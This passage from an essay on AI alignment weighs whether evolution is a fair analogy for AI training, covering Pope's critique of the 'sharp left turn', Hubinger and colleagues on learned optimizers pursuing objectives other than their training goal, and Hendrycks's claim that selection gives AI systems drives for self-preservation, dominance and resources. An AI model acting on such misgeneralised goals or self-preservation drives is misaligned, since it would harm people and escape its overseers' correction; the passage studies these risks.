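The first three premises are hard to dispute, so the argument depends mainly on whether training resembles evolution closely enough. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that it doesn't. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted jump in AI abilities that efforts to keep AI safe fail to match. Evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by changing the genes that set their inborn rewards and ways of learning, and each person then formed values over a lifetime. It could make only one round of changes per generation, or about every 25 years, whereas AI developers repeatedly adjust the trained network itself in response to what it has just done.

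Pope also reads the example of modern food differently. People learned to love ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding in the world they live in, rather than by forming their values in one environment and misapplying them in another. The lesson for AI developers would be to avoid rewarding behaviour they don't want.

This weakens the comparison, but the worry behind it doesn't depend on evolution. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a trained model may search for ways to reach an objective, and that this objective can differ from the one its developers used in training. The robot's training fitted two goals, knowing the building and having no blanks on its display. If both always earned the same reward, adjusting its network directly wouldn't distinguish between them. But a difference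 between goals need not be dangerous. A robot that cared only about its display would mostly be a nuisance. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also depends on the difference becoming more harmful as an AI becomes more capable, which is plausible if the AI gains the power to act on its goals without people's consent.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection, which will give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, criticises that argument. Their criticism doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which uses evolution only as an example of a process that produced goals other than the one it selected for.

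Pope's reply is a stronger defense of ordinary training than of growing goals from drives. A designer who gives an agent a few inborn rewards and leaves the rest to experience is doing much the same as evolution did, and gives up some of the direct control that distinguishes ordinary training from evolution. But unlike evolution, the designer can choose the drives with a result in mind, examine the agent as it learns, and start again if it develops the wrong goals.

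Pope could answer that human development has turned out rather well, since it produced people who value honesty and compassion. But people judge that result by values the same process gave them. An AI's designer would judge the process from outside, and the agent could be satisfied with values that the designer considered a failure.
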